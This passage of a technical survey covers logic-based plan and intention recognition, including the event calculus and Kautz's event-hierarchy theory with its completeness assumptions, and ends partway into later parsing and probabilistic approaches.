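# Plan and intention recognition with logic and the event calculus

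## The problem and the logic it is stated in

Plan recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to do from its actions. The agent can be a person or a program, and the system that draws the inference is the recogniser. Much of the early work concerned stories and conversation, where a reader or listener has to infer unstated motives. Han and Pereira, in *State-of-the-Art of Intention Recognition and its use in Decision Making*, include computer interfaces, traffic monitoring, help for elderly people living alone and military settings among current applications. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, calls recognition the inverse of planning. A planner searches for actions that would achieve a given goal, while a recogniser is given some of the actions and searches for the goal.

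### Inputs and outputs

Freedman and Zilberstein (2019), in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, write a recognition problem as a triple, R = (KB, O, H). KB is a knowledge base containing the recogniser's information about the agent and its surroundings. O is a sequence of observations, and H is the list of hypotheses the recogniser selects from.

The observations are usually actions, such as walking to a door. They can also be changes in the state of the world. The definition in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), for example, counts a new location as an observation. The observations seldom cover everything the agent does. A sensor may not detect some kinds of action, and a written account may include only the important ones.

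The knowledge base is commonly either a plan library, which lists plans and their steps, or a planning domain, which describes the available actions and their effects. A recogniser that uses a library can find only plans that are stored there or that the library's rules can generate. If it has a planning domain instead, it works out possible plans from the actions, so the designer can change the list of hypotheses without changing the knowledge base, provided that the agent could achieve any new goals with the actions described.

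In goal recognition, the hypotheses are candidate goals. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) states the task as ranking the candidates or assigning them a probability distribution, with the true goal at the top. This formulation assumes that the true goal is among the candidates. Freedman and Zilberstein point out that the case in which no hypothesis is right is much harder to define, because a probability distribution over the candidates only compares them with one another. Some candidate will still come first even if the designer left out the agent's actual goal.

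A small example from Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, shows how the parts fit together. Their plan library describes an operator on a space station who may want more power, more oxygen or a higher temperature. The recogniser sees the operator open access panel 1 and start generator B. Both steps belong to the plan for generating power and to the plan for generating oxygen, so the recogniser can return both goals with a plan for each. It can also predict that an operator who wants oxygen will go on to start the oxygen generator, which would distinguish the two goals. The observations do not support the third goal, raising the temperature, but they do not rule it out, since an operator can pursue two goals at once.

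### Activity, plan, goal and intention

*Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) uses the terms goal recognition, plan recognition and intention recognition interchangeably, while granting that subtle differences exist. Freedman and Zilberstein distinguish the terms by the question the recogniser has to answer: what the agent is doing at the moment (activity recognition), what it is doing overall (plan recognition), or why it is doing it (intent recognition). Intent recognition is often called goal recognition because most systems represent the "why" as a condition that the agent wants to bring about.

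Plan recognition normally identifies both the goal and the steps toward it. Working out the steps takes extra time, and Han and Pereira note that a designer may prefer to identify only the goal where speed matters, as in a program that offers help while someone is using a computer.

An intention is more than a goal because the agent has settled on a course of action and normally persists with it unless new reasons make it reconsider. Han and Pereira, who take this view from the philosopher Michael Bratman among others, conclude that a recogniser also needs to know what changed in the agent's circumstances, since the observed actions alone cannot account for a change of intention. For years, a person might want to visit the coast (a goal in the loose sense) but never pack a bag. Once they have bought a ticket, they will probably look for another train if the first one is cancelled, and a recogniser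 that knows about the intention can predict this.

Activity recognition is further from identifying a purpose than the other three. *A Logic Programming Approach to Activity Recognition* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2010) describes a system that labels behaviour in surveillance videos. Its label "immobile" is meant for a person who is resting in a chair or on the floor, or who has fallen there. The system relied mainly on how long a person stayed still, so it wrongly applied the label to people who were still for other reasons, such as watching a fight or waiting for someone. A better detector would not always reveal a person's purpose, because even the correct label covers both a person who chose to sit down and one who fainted and had no purpose. To infer a purpose from behaviour, the recogniser needs knowledge about which goals lead people to behave that way.

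### Three settings

How much an action reveals depends on the agent's attitude to being watched. Kautz and Goldman et al. both credit Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen with distinguishing intended from keyhole recognition in 1981. The three were working on question-answering systems. *Beyond question answering* (1982), the book version of their work, starts from the observation that users expect such a system to respond to their unstated goals.

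In intended recognition, the agent shapes its actions so that the recogniser will understand them, as when someone points at a jar on a high shelf. The recogniser may assume that the gesture has a purpose and that the agent thought it was enough to convey that purpose. This assumption rules out many otherwise possible interpretations.

In keyhole recognition, the agent neither helps nor hinders the recogniser, which watches ordinary behaviour and cannot treat any action as a message. Some definitions, such as that in the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), also require the agent to be unaware of the recogniser. A shopper who knows about a camera but does not care would fall outside that definition, though the inference is the same whether or not the shopper knows. The survey reports that the vast majority of methods at that time were built for the keyhole setting.

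An adversarial agent works against the recogniser. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, Geib and Goldman (2001) consider an intruder in a computer network and say that the first assumption to fail is that the recogniser sees every action. The recogniser may still see the effects of a hidden action. If an intruder erases the event logs unobserved, the recogniser can infer the erasure from the missing logs. Their method still assumes that every reported observation is true and in the right order. They concede that a hostile agent puts this in doubt too, since an analyst who receives a report of massing troops, for example, would have to check it before drawing any conclusion about the enemy's goals.

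For each of these settings, Kautz also asks whether the recogniser has complete knowledge of the domain and whether the agent may follow a mistaken plan. Kautz's theory assumes the easiest combination, in which the agent makes no errors, the recogniser knows every plan, and the observation is keyhole.

### Deduction, abduction and negation as failure

Deduction derives conclusions that must be true if the premises are. If the space-station operator carries out the whole oxygen plan, and that plan includes starting generator B, then the operator starts generator B. Plan recognition has to infer the plan from the starting of the generator. Deduction cannot do this, because the rule only supports inferences from plans to steps, and a step may belong to several plans or to none.

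Abduction is inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In the usual logical form, the recogniser has background rules B and an observation O, and it looks for a set of hypotheses H such that B and H together entail O. A hypothesis might be that the operator is carrying out the oxygen plan, or the power plan. The conclusion is always provisional, since a different hypothesis may explain the same facts. As far as Goldman and colleagues know, Eugene Charniak was the first to argue that plan recognition is best understood as abduction.

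Kautz objects that it is unclear what a recogniser should conclude when many plans entail the observations, and that in quite ordinary cases no plan entails them. Suppose the library contains a plan to get food by buying it at a supermarket, and the agent walks to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan entails going to some supermarket, but it does not entail going to that one or walking there. An abductive recogniser must therefore be free to assume extra details, such as "the agent chose to walk", but it also needs some limit on those assumptions, or it could explain any observation by assuming it. One remedy is to give each assumption a cost and look for the explanation with the lowest cost. Kautz replied in 1991 that nobody had a theory of where the costs come from. Kautz instead added explicit assumptions that the plan library is complete, after which ordinary deduction yields whatever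 the simplest explanations have in common.

The objection about entailment arises because a plan library alone provides too few background rules, and a designer can add rules about how people travel and choose shops. The objection about competing explanations is harder to answer, and much of the later work on recognition is an attempt to answer it.

Negation as failure is a convention of logic programming, in which a program is a set of rules and running it means searching for proofs. The program treats "not P" as true when it has tried every way of proving P and failed. Similarly, a passenger who finds no 4:10 train in a railway timetable concludes that there is none. A new fact can overturn such a conclusion by making P provable, whereas in classical deduction a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. The convention is reliable only to the extent that the record is complete, which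 limits its use in plan and intention recognition, where observations usually have gaps.

### The event calculus

A recogniser that watches an agent over time also has to keep track of what is true at each moment. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced a logic for this, the event calculus, in *A logic-based calculus of events* (1986). Its basic objects are events, times and fluents. A fluent is a property whose value can change, such as whether a radio is on. The dialect that Artikis and colleagues use for recognition has these four predicates at its centre:

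| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| happensAt(E, T) | Event E occurs at time T |
| initiatedAt(F = V, T) | At time T a period starts in which fluent F has value V |
| terminatedAt(F = V, T) | At time T a period in which F has value V ends |
| holdsAt(F = V, T) | Fluent F has value V at time T |

The designer writes rules for initiatedAt and terminatedAt, which describe what each kind of event does. The observations supply the happensAt facts. The general axioms then yield holdsAt. In the axioms below the arrow means "if", a comma means "and", and "not" is negation as failure:

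```
holdsAt(F = V, T)      ← initiatedAt(F = V, Ts), Ts < T,
                         not broken(F = V, Ts, T)

broken(F = V, Ts, T)   ← terminatedAt(F = V, Tf), Ts < Tf < T

broken(F = V1, Ts, T)  ← initiatedAt(F = V2, Tf), V1 ≠ V2, Ts < Tf < T
```

In words, a fluent has a value at time T if some earlier event started that value and nothing has ended it since. The last rule covers fluents with more than two values. If a radio changes from a news station to a music station, the start of "station = music" also ends "station = news", so the designer doesn't need to write a separate rule for the ending.

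The "not" in the holdsAt rule produces inertia, the default that a fluent keeps its value until some event changes it. Inertia is an answer to the frame problem, which Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, describes as the problem of representing the effects of actions without listing everything they leave unchanged. Without such a default, somebody would have to state that closing a window does not switch off the radio, and write a similar statement for every other pairing of an action and a fluent it does not affect.

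Take a radio that someone switches on at time 3 and off at time 9, with whole numbers for times. The designer's rules and the observations are:

```
initiatedAt(radio = on, T)    ← happensAt(switch_on, T)
terminatedAt(radio = on, T)   ← happensAt(switch_off, T)

happensAt(switch_on, 3)
happensAt(switch_off, 9)
```

The fluent radio = on holds from time 4 to time 9. It does not hold at 3 because the axiom requires a start strictly before T. At 4 there is such a start, at 3, and no ending between 3 and 4, so the radio is on. The same reasoning applies at every time up to 9. The radio is still on at 9 because the switching off happens at 9 itself, not strictly between 3 and 9. At 10 the ending at 9 does lie between 3 and 10, so holdsAt(radio = on, 10) fails.

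This treatment of the end point is a convention, and dialects differ. Shanahan uses the same one. In *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, Kowalski (1992) treats a property that ends at time T as no longer holding at T, so the radio would already be off at 9. He notes that other conventions would also work. The choice seldom matters, but a difference of one time-point can be confusing when two systems label the same recording.

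A missing observation does more harm. If nobody records that the radio was switched off, the program concludes that it is on at 10, at 100 and at every later time. In Kowalski's example, the record shows that Bob gave a book to John and that Mary later gave the same book to Bob, but not how Mary got it. No recorded event ends John's possession, so after Mary's gift the axiom implies, absurdly, that John and Bob both have the book. Kowalski suggests limiting how long some properties persist, and says that the axiom needs revision wherever information is incomplete.

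So far, the program has used deduction, together with negation as failure, to derive what is true from the events that happened and their effects. Shanahan explains that the same axioms also support abduction, which starts from what is true and infers events that would explain it. Suppose the record shows that someone switched the radio on at 3 and that it was off at 10. The axioms require some event to have turned it off strictly between those times. Switching it off at any time from 4 to 9 would explain the observation, and nothing in the record favours any of those times. Planning has the same logical form, except that the result is a goal instead of an observation.

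Abduction recovers only the event here, not the goal behind it. The person may have switched off the radio to sleep or to hear the telephone, and the axioms of the event calculus include neither goal. A recogniser can infer such goals only if someone adds rules that connect them with actions, for instance that a person who wants to sleep switches off the radio and then the lamp. With that rule, seeing the lamp go out at time 10 would be evidence that the person wanted to sleep rather than hear the telephone.

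## Plan libraries as event hierarchies: Kautz's theory, 1978 to 1991

A rule such as "a person who wants to sleep switches off the lamp" goes from a purpose to an action, but a recogniser has to infer the purpose from the action. One early approach was to guess a single plan at the outset and repair it as observations came in. Another was to reverse the rules and search through the resulting possibilities.

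Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, took the guess-and-repair approach. Their system, BELIEVER, was also a psychological theory of how people understand what someone else is doing. Kautz (1987), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*, recounts the experiments behind it. The experimenters gave people simple descriptions of a series of actions by one agent, stopping at various points to ask for a summary, the agent's purpose, or a prediction of the next action. The summaries often included actions that people expected but the description had left out. When the plan was unclear, people gave a sketchy summary and did not list alternatives. They also often said that the agent had tried to do something and failed for some reason.

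Schmidt concluded that people settle on one hypothesis early, then revise it and fill in the details. Schmidt and Sridharan (1977) had already named this strategy "hypothesize and revise" in *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm*. BELIEVER followed it closely. Once it had the setting of a story, it retrieved one plan from memory and compared each observation with the steps that could come next. If an observation did not fit, routines called critics changed the plan to allow for an error or an accident. The strategy leaves open how a recogniser should proceed when the first few actions fit many plans equally well, the question that interested Kautz.

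James Allen, who worked on dialogue, reversed the rules. In planning, anyone who wants to unlock a door should want the key, because having the key is a precondition of unlocking. Under one of Allen's rules, a person who wants the key may want to unlock the door. More generally, an action may indicate a plan that includes it. Such a rule is unsound, since the person might want the key to copy it.

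Kautz objects that reversed rules generate "staggering numbers" of possible plans. If every action could serve three purposes, and each of those could serve three more, five rounds of inference would produce 243 candidates. Allen's program therefore scored the chains of inference and pursued the best one first. It lowered a chain's score if any action in it had false preconditions, and raised the score if the observed action and the expected goal involved the same objects. It also penalised a chain if many rules applied at its last step, on the grounds that a speaker who wants to be understood avoids ambiguity. But Allen did not derive the scores from a theory of probability or logic, and the program did not combine several observations. The theory also did not specify which rules to apply or when to stop.

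### Abstraction and decomposition

Kautz wanted a theory that included those decisions. He first outlined it in 1986 and then developed it in his doctoral thesis, which Allen supervised. In his theory, the recogniser adds explicit assumptions to its plan library and then reasons by ordinary deduction.

The plan library is an event hierarchy, a set of logical statements about types of event. Kautz calls both plans and actions "events" because a plan can be a step in a larger plan. He also gives each individual event its own name in the logic. A type and a time would not be enough to identify it, since two events of the same general type can happen at once.

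Two relations connect the event types. In the formulas, ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is an x", → means "implies", and ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

| Relation | Form of the axiom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction ("is a kind of") | ∀x E1(x) → E2(x) | Making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles |
| Decomposition ("has as a step") | ∀x E0(x) → E1(f1(x)) ∧ … ∧ En(fn(x)) ∧ κ | Making a pasta dish has making noodles, making sauce and boiling as steps |

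In a decomposition axiom, f1(x) stands for the event that fills the first role in x, f2(x) for the event that fills the second, and so on. The numbers are labels and do not fix the order of the steps. The constraints on the plan, written κ, set the order. For a pasta dish, they require the same cook to carry out every step, to boil the noodles made earlier, and to be dexterous and in the kitchen. They also include the plan's effect, a dish that is ready to eat.

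Kautz complains that work on hierarchical planning often confuses abstraction with decomposition, which support different inferences. A cook who makes spaghetti is already making noodles, whereas a cook who boils something has carried out only one part of making a pasta dish. The two relations also interact, because specific types of event inherit the steps of more general ones. Making spaghetti marinara has the same three steps as making a pasta dish, but the noodles have to be spaghetti and the sauce has to be marinara.

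This also lets Kautz represent plans that contain a condition. For example, picking up a pan requires putting on a mitt first only if the pan is hot. A decomposition axiom cannot include that condition, so Kautz divides picking up a pan into two kinds of event, one for hot pans and one for cool pans, and adds the mitt step only to the first.

The End events at the top of the hierarchy are activities that are not steps of any larger one. In this theory, recognising a plan means describing the End events to which the observed actions belong.

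### Why one observed step proves nothing

Kautz's standard example has four End events and three kinds of step:

```
GoHiking(x)   → End(x) ∧ GoToWoods(s1(x))
Hunt(x)       → End(x) ∧ GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToWoods(s2(x))
RobBank(x)    → End(x) ∧ GetGun(s1(x)) ∧ GoToBank(s2(x))
CashCheck(x)  → End(x) ∧ GoToBank(s1(x))
```

Each line holds for every x and combines an abstraction axiom with a decomposition axiom. Suppose the recogniser observes GetGun(C), where C names a particular act of getting a gun. It does not follow that the agent is going to hunt or rob a bank, though that conclusion seems reasonable, because all the arrows lead from plans to steps. All four lines are still true if the agent gets a gun and nothing else ever happens, so the recogniser cannot even deduce that some End event is taking place.

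If the designer strengthened the arrows to "if and only if", an event x would be a robbery exactly when its first step is getting a gun and its second is going to a bank. The recogniser still could not infer a robbery from seeing the agent do both, because it would need to know that the two actions are steps of the same event x, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

A still stronger axiom would imply a robbery whenever someone gets a gun and someone goes to a bank. Kautz has three objections. First, nobody can state sufficient conditions for many activities. Second, the recogniser would have to wait until it had seen every step, although a major reason for recognising plans is to predict future steps. Third, the axiom would wrongly imply a robbery when a person with a gun stops at a bank to cash a check on the way to a hunting trip.

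### The four assumptions

Kautz's solution is to assume that the library is complete. He divides this assumption into three, which a program can compute from the library before it observes anything, and adds a fourth that depends on the observations.

**Exhaustiveness.** The known kinds of an event type are its only kinds. For the type End, the assumption is:

```
∀x  End(x) → GoHiking(x) ∨ Hunt(x) ∨ RobBank(x) ∨ CashCheck(x)
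```

The recogniser can then reason by elimination. In Kautz's cooking library, a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto must be marinara.

**Disjointness.** No single event belongs to two types unless the library provides for it. One instance is:

```
∀x  ¬Hunt(x) ∨ ¬RobBank(x)
```

The agent can still hunt and rob a bank on the same day, but these will be two events. A single event can belong to two types if one type is a kind of the other, or if the library contains a third type that is a kind of both. For example, no pasta dish is a meat dish by default, but the designer can remove this assumption by adding meat ravioli as a kind of both.

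**Component/use.** Every event is either an End event or a step of some larger event in the library. For the two actions in the example, this gives the following, where a is the action and p is the larger event:

```
∀a  GetGun(a)   → ∃p [ (Hunt(p) ∨ RobBank(p)) ∧ s1(p) = a ]

∀a  GoToBank(a) → ∃p [ (RobBank(p) ∧ s2(p) = a)
                     ∨ (CashCheck(p) ∧ s1(p) = a) ]
```

These formulas lead from actions to plans, as Allen's reversed rules did, but each one lists all the possible plans, joined by "or". The recogniser therefore does not have to choose among them.

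The list has to include plans that use the action under a more specific description. In the cooking library, only making a pasta dish has a step called "make sauce", but making chicken marinara includes making marinara, which is a kind of sauce. If a recogniser's only input was that the cook was making some sauce, and it looked up "make sauce" alone, it would wrongly conclude that the cook was making a pasta dish. Kautz points out that predicate completion, an existing method for turning "if" rules into "if and only if" rules, leads to this mistake.

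**Minimum cardinality.** The agent is carrying out as few End events as the observations allow. Kautz writes this as a sequence of statements, each weaker than the one before:

```
MA0   ¬∃u     End(u)
MA1   ∀u,v    End(u) ∧ End(v) → u = v
MA2   ∀u,v,w  End(u) ∧ End(v) ∧ End(w) → (v = w) ∨ (u = w) ∨ (u = v)
```

MA0 means that there are no End events, MA1 that there is at most one, MA2 that there are at most two, and so on. The recogniser adopts the first statement in the sequence that is consistent with the observations, the library and the other three assumptions.

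One observation is often enough for a useful prediction. If the recogniser sees the cook making some kind of noodles, the component/use assumption implies that the cook is making a pasta dish, but not which one. Every pasta dish involves boiling, so the recogniser can predict that the cook will boil the noodles. Kautz remarks that a helpful observer might then fetch a pot of water, and an enemy might turn off the water supply.

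### Deriving a robbery and withdrawing it

Suppose now that the recogniser observes GetGun(C) and GoToBank(D). The derivation goes as follows.

1. By component/use, C is a step of some event I, and I is a hunt or a robbery.
2. Likewise, D is a step of some event J, and J is either a robbery or the cashing of a check.
3. All of these are End events, so I and J are End events.
4. MA0 is now inconsistent, because there is at least one End event. MA1 is consistent, so the recogniser adopts it and concludes that I and J are the same event.
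5. If this event were a hunt, disjointness would prevent it from being a robbery or the cashing of a check as well, which would contradict step 2. It is therefore a robbery.

Without the fourth assumption, the recogniser would have to stop after step 3. It could infer that the agent is hunting or robbing a bank, and that the agent is robbing a bank or cashing a check, but it could not combine these two conclusions.

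If the recogniser then learns that the agent is not robbing a bank, I must be a hunt and J must be the cashing of a check. These are disjoint types, so I and J cannot be the same event. MA1 is therefore no longer consistent, and the recogniser falls back on MA2. It concludes that the agent has two unrelated plans, to hunt and to cash a check. Since hunting involves a trip to the woods, it also predicts that trip, which the robbery explanation gave no reason to expect.

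The robbery no longer follows once the new fact is added, even though every step of the proof is classical deduction. The premises change because the recogniser selects the fourth assumption again for each set of observations. The other three assumptions stay the same until the designer alters the library.

The reasoning also works for events that are not actions. Kautz applies it to medical diagnosis, with diseases as End events and symptoms as their steps. In a simplified example from the expert system CADUCEUS, a patient has jaundice and pallor. Jaundice indicates too much bilirubin in the blood, which in this library results from haemolytic anaemia or from one of several disorders of the liver and bile ducts. Pallor indicates anaemia or shock. If one disease causes both symptoms, it must be haemolytic anaemia, the only one of the listed causes of jaundice that is also a kind of anaemia.

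### Circumscription and covering models

Kautz shows that the first three of the four assumptions are instances of circumscription, a method John McCarthy introduced in 1980. Circumscribing a property means assuming that it holds only for things that must have it, given the facts. For example, a planner that has to pick up a block can circumscribe "is on top of" and conclude that nothing is on the block unless the facts imply that something is.

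The exact definition uses models, which are possible situations in which a given set of statements are all true. Circumscribing a property keeps only the models that are minimal in that property. A model is minimal if no other model is the same except that some of the things with the property lack it.

Kautz circumscribes the event hierarchy three times, each time using the result of the previous round:

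| Resulting assumption | Types kept as small as possible | Statements used |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustiveness | All types that have more specific kinds | The abstraction axioms |
| Disjointness | All types except the most general one, "any event" | The abstraction axioms and exhaustiveness |
| Component/use | All types except End | The whole hierarchy, exhaustiveness and disjointness |

In the last round, End events can occur on their own, but any other event occurs only if it is directly or indirectly a step of an End event. Kautz calls the remaining models covering models, because each event in them is covered by an End event. Before the recogniser counts End events, its conclusions are the statements that are true in every covering model in which the observations are true.

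For GetGun(C), there are essentially two such models: the agent gets a gun and goes to the woods as the two steps of a hunt, or gets a gun and goes to a bank as the two steps of a robbery. There is no longer a model in which the agent gets a gun and nothing else happens. This is because Kautz circumscribes the library alone and adds the observation afterwards. If the observation were already among the facts, they would require the agent to get a gun, and the model in which nothing explains it would remain.

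The fourth assumption needs a separate rule because this kind of circumscription compares sets by inclusion, not size. Suppose the End events are A and B in one model and only C in another. The second model has fewer End events, but {C} is not a subset of {A, B}, so circumscription prefers neither. Kautz therefore adds a rule that keeps only the covering models with the fewest End events, called the minimum covering models.

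The thesis gets around this with a more flexible circumscription, also defined by McCarthy, in which other parts of the model may change while one property shrinks. If everything except End may change, C can swap places with A, which leaves A as the only End event in the second model. Since {A} is a subset of {A, B}, the two models can now be compared. Kautz proves that whatever follows from this circumscription also holds in all minimum covering models, provided that every model of the hierarchy is infinite and that some model of the observations and the closed library has finitely many End events.

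Circumscription is hard to use directly because its general formula ranges over all possible properties, and no mechanical method picks out the useful ones. For event hierarchies, Kautz gives simple rules that produce ordinary first-order formulas, such as the ones above for getting a gun.

Kautz also points out a connection with the frame problem, which researchers had been using circumscription to address. One way to express that most actions don't change an object's colour is to say that if the colour changed, somebody painted or burned the object. This leads from a change to all the actions that could have caused it. A component/use assumption has the same form and leads from an action to all the plans that could include it.

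### From the theory to a program

The theory allows infinitely many conclusions, and its fourth assumption requires checking whether a set of first-order statements is consistent, which no program can do in every case. Kautz's Lisp program therefore computes only some of the conclusions. It builds an explanation graph for each observation, matches the graphs with one another, and keeps track of the possible groupings.

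An explanation graph runs from the observed action up to an End event. For example, making marinara sauce can be a step in making spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. The first is a pasta dish and the second a meat dish, but both are meals, so the two paths in the graph separate at the sauce and join again at "prepare meal". If paths never joined, the graph could grow exponentially with the size of the library. In all of Kautz's examples, the graph stayed smaller than the library, although he concedes that exponential growth is possible in the worst case.

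As the program builds a graph, it checks the constraints and drops a path if it can prove that one of them is false. Given that the cook is clumsy, for example, it drops all the pasta dishes. It also stores the earliest and latest possible start and end of each event, and narrows these limits as it gets more information.

In one of Kautz's examples, the constraints alone are enough to identify the speaker's plan. A speaker asks, "Can you give me the salt?" According to the library, the question may be a direct request for information or an indirect request for the salt, and either request may be part of a plan to find something out or to obtain something. Two of the four combinations are impossible because the request does not suit the plan. The third, in which the speaker wants to find out whether the hearer can pass the salt, requires that the speaker not already know this, and the recogniser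 has been told that the speaker does. This leaves only the plan to obtain the salt.

To match two graphs, the program treats their End events as the same event and works downward, keeping the combinations whose types and constraints are compatible. For example, a graph for marinara sauce allows a pasta dish or a meat dish, and a graph for noodles allows only a pasta dish, so the combined graph contains only spaghetti marinara. The program stores and reuses the result for each pair of nodes, so the new graph's size is at worst roughly the product of the old graphs' sizes. Without this reuse, the growth could be exponential.

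Grouping takes the most computation. The program tries assigning each new observation to a new End event and to each existing one. It reports only the hypotheses with the fewest End events, but it has to keep the others in case a later observation rules those out. Kautz puts the worst case at about 2ⁿ hypotheses for n observations. This is too low if any subset of the observations could belong together, because the program then keeps every possible grouping. Ten observations can be grouped in 115,975 ways, while 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

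Kautz's remedy is a recency rule. The program attaches each observation to the End event with the most recently observed steps. If that is inconsistent, it tries the next most recent one, and it starts a new End event only when all of them fail. With this rule, the thesis version of the program keeps a single hypothesis with at most n graphs, so storage grows in proportion to n. Kautz says all earlier recognisers used some form of this rule. But the program can make a wrong attachment early on and then miss the correct interpretation, or find none at all.

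Kautz's thesis gives another reason for favouring earlier conclusions, using a story about Leo, who needs cash, takes out a shotgun and goes to the bank. Later that day, someone sees Leo in the woods. Before that sighting, the fewest-events rule yields a robbery. Going to the woods cannot be part of a robbery, so the recogniser then needs two End events, and there is more than one way to choose them. Leo may have robbed the bank and later gone hiking or hunting, or he may have cashed a check and gone hunting with the gun, so the recogniser can no longer conclude that there was a robbery.

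Kautz thinks readers instead go on believing in the robbery. He therefore defines an incremental version of the theory, in which the recogniser adds an End event when it has to but keeps what it has already concluded. He offers the story as an appeal to intuition and did not test it on readers. The incremental version could also preserve a mistake, since the sighting in the woods is some evidence that the gun was for hunting.

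The program falls short of the theory in other ways. It does not reason downward from a plan to its steps, so given that a dish is either spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto, it does not infer that the noodles are spaghetti. The 1991 version allows each type only one direct abstraction, so it cannot treat meat ravioli as both a pasta dish and a meat dish. It can also miss a contradiction and group observations that do not belong together, although it can usually recover if later observations reveal the mistake.

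### A session at a computer terminal

People at a computer often switch between unfinished tasks, so a recogniser that expects one plan at a time will fail. Kautz uses a small library with two End events, renaming a file and modifying a file. The user can rename a file in two ways.

| Activity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Rename by copying | Copy the file to the new name, then delete the original |
| Rename by moving | Use the move command |
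| Modify | Copy the file to a backup, edit the original, then delete the backup |

The user types three commands:

```
copy foo bar
copy jack sprat
delete foo
```

After the first command, the recogniser infers by component/use that the copying is part of either renaming foo by copying or modifying it. The second command leads to the same two possibilities for jack. The recogniser tries to treat the two commands as parts of one End event, but each of these plans has only one copying step and the two copyings happened at different times, so there must be two End events.

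The deletion of foo can be the last step of either kind of plan. If there are still only two End events, the deletion belongs with one of the earlier commands. It does not fit with the copying of jack, since renaming jack would end with the deletion of jack, and modifying jack would end with the deletion of the backup, sprat. That leaves the copying of foo. Modifying foo would end with the deletion of the backup, bar, while renaming foo would end with the deletion of foo, as observed.

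The recogniser concludes that the user has renamed foo to bar by copying, and that the plan for jack is still open. A help program could point out that the move command does the same job in one step. With the recency rule, the recogniser would first try the deletion with jack, find that it does not fit, and then reach the same conclusion.

The result still depends on the fourth assumption. The recogniser's observations may be incomplete, so foo could be the backup from an earlier, unobserved copying, and deleting it would then complete a third, unrelated plan. The recogniser rules out this explanation only because it requires one more End event.

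### Limits of the theory

The theory's most basic limit is that it assumes the plan library is complete. If an agent gets a gun in order to sell it, and the library has no such plan, the recogniser will deduce that the agent is hunting or robbing a bank. Kautz intended the theory for stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list all the ways of reaching a goal in advance. He considered letting the recogniser build new plans from the preconditions and effects of actions, as Allen's system did, but that would allow infinitely many plans, and he had no way to control the search.

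The theory also assumes that every action has a purpose and that agents make no mistakes, although real people plan badly and change their minds. As a partial repair, Kautz suggests adding an End event called Error, with a special kind for each observable action, so that any action can be a mistake. Under the fewest-events rule, one robbery is then a better explanation than two separate errors. But with a single observation, one error is no more complicated than one plan, so the recogniser could conclude from the gun only that the agent is hunting, robbing a bank or making a mistake.

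Kautz's theory does not represent goals and beliefs explicitly. The library contains robbing a bank, but not wanting money or believing that the bank has some. Kautz acknowledges that he does not distinguish between what an agent wants to happen and what will happen, because he assumes that all plans succeed. Such a recogniser therefore cannot represent an agent who goes to a bank falsely believing that it is open.

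The theory also doesn't account for how common each plan is. Under it, hunting and robbing a bank are equally good explanations of the gun, and one robbery is a better explanation than a hunt and a cashed check, even in a town where many people hunt and nobody has ever robbed the bank. Kautz accepts that in some domains the recogniser has to identify the most likely plan, and expects that others could add probabilities to the theory.

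The recogniser also needs someone to describe the actions for it. This is reasonable for written stories and typed commands, which already consist of words. But a person watching a cook sees only moving hands and still understands that the cook is rolling out dough. Kautz notes that there was plenty of research on both perception and plan recognition, but few people had tried to connect the two.

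Kautz's last difficulty is that End events mark the point at which nothing more needs explaining, but it is not clear where that point is. Someone who cashes a check normally wants the money for something, so cashing a check could be a step in buying groceries, and buying groceries a step in feeding a family. Kautz wonders whether "stay alive" might be the only real End event. In that case, the fourth assumption would no longer favour the robbery, since hunting and cashing a check would both be steps of the same End event. He concludes that context must help determine how far an explanation should go, but the theory cannot represent context.

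## Choosing among explanations: parsing, abduction and probability, 1988 to 2009

Because Kautz's recogniser does not rank the explanations it returns, it is of little use to a program that must decide whether to raise an alarm about someone with a gun. Its search can also take a very long time. Between 1988 and 2009, researchers looked for restrictions that would make recognition faster and for principled ways to prefer one explanation to another.

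### Plans as grammars

Marc Vilain studied the question of speed in *Getting Serious about Parsing Plans* (1990), which treats Kautz's event hierarchy as a grammar. For the library of hunting and robbery, such a grammar could look like this:

```
Day        → End | End Day
End        → GoHiking | Hunt | RobBank | CashCheck
GoHiking   → GoToWoods
Hunt       → GetGun GoToWoods
RobBank    → GetGun GoToBank
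CashCheck  → GoToBank
```

The arrow means "can consist of" and the bar means "or". The first line allows several plans in a row, the second comes from abstraction, and the others come from decomposition. The observed actions correspond to the words of a sentence, and an explanation corresponds to a parse, the tree that shows how the words form phrases. Standard parsing algorithms take time at most proportional to the cube of the number of words, so doubling the number of observations makes parsing take at most about eight times as long.

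A parser of this kind requires the steps of each plan to come in a fixed order and the agent to finish one plan before starting another. It also assigns each action to a single plan. Goldman and colleagues stress that Vilain used restricted cases like these to investigate the complexity of Kautz's theory, and did not propose parsing as a general solution.

People often behave in ways that the restrictions exclude. Suppose an agent gets a gun, stops at a bank to cash a check, and then goes to the woods to hunt. The stop at the bank separates the two steps of the hunt, so the grammar cannot produce this explanation, and the only parse is a robbery followed by a hike.

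A designer could add a rule for every possible order of the steps, but a plan with ten unordered steps would need 3,628,800 rules. Two ten-step plans can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, even if each has a fixed order. A parse tree also cannot represent a step shared by two plans, because a word in the tree cannot belong to two separate phrases. The space-station operator, for example, may open access panel 1 to produce both power and oxygen.

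Without the restrictions, finding the fewest End events can be as hard as set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the observed actions, and each set contains the steps of one plan. No known algorithm solves every case of set cover in polynomial time. Michael Wellman and David Pynadath later added probabilities to the grammar so a recogniser could rank the parses, but Goldman and colleagues point out that this method had the same difficulty with interleaved plans.

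### Abduction with costs

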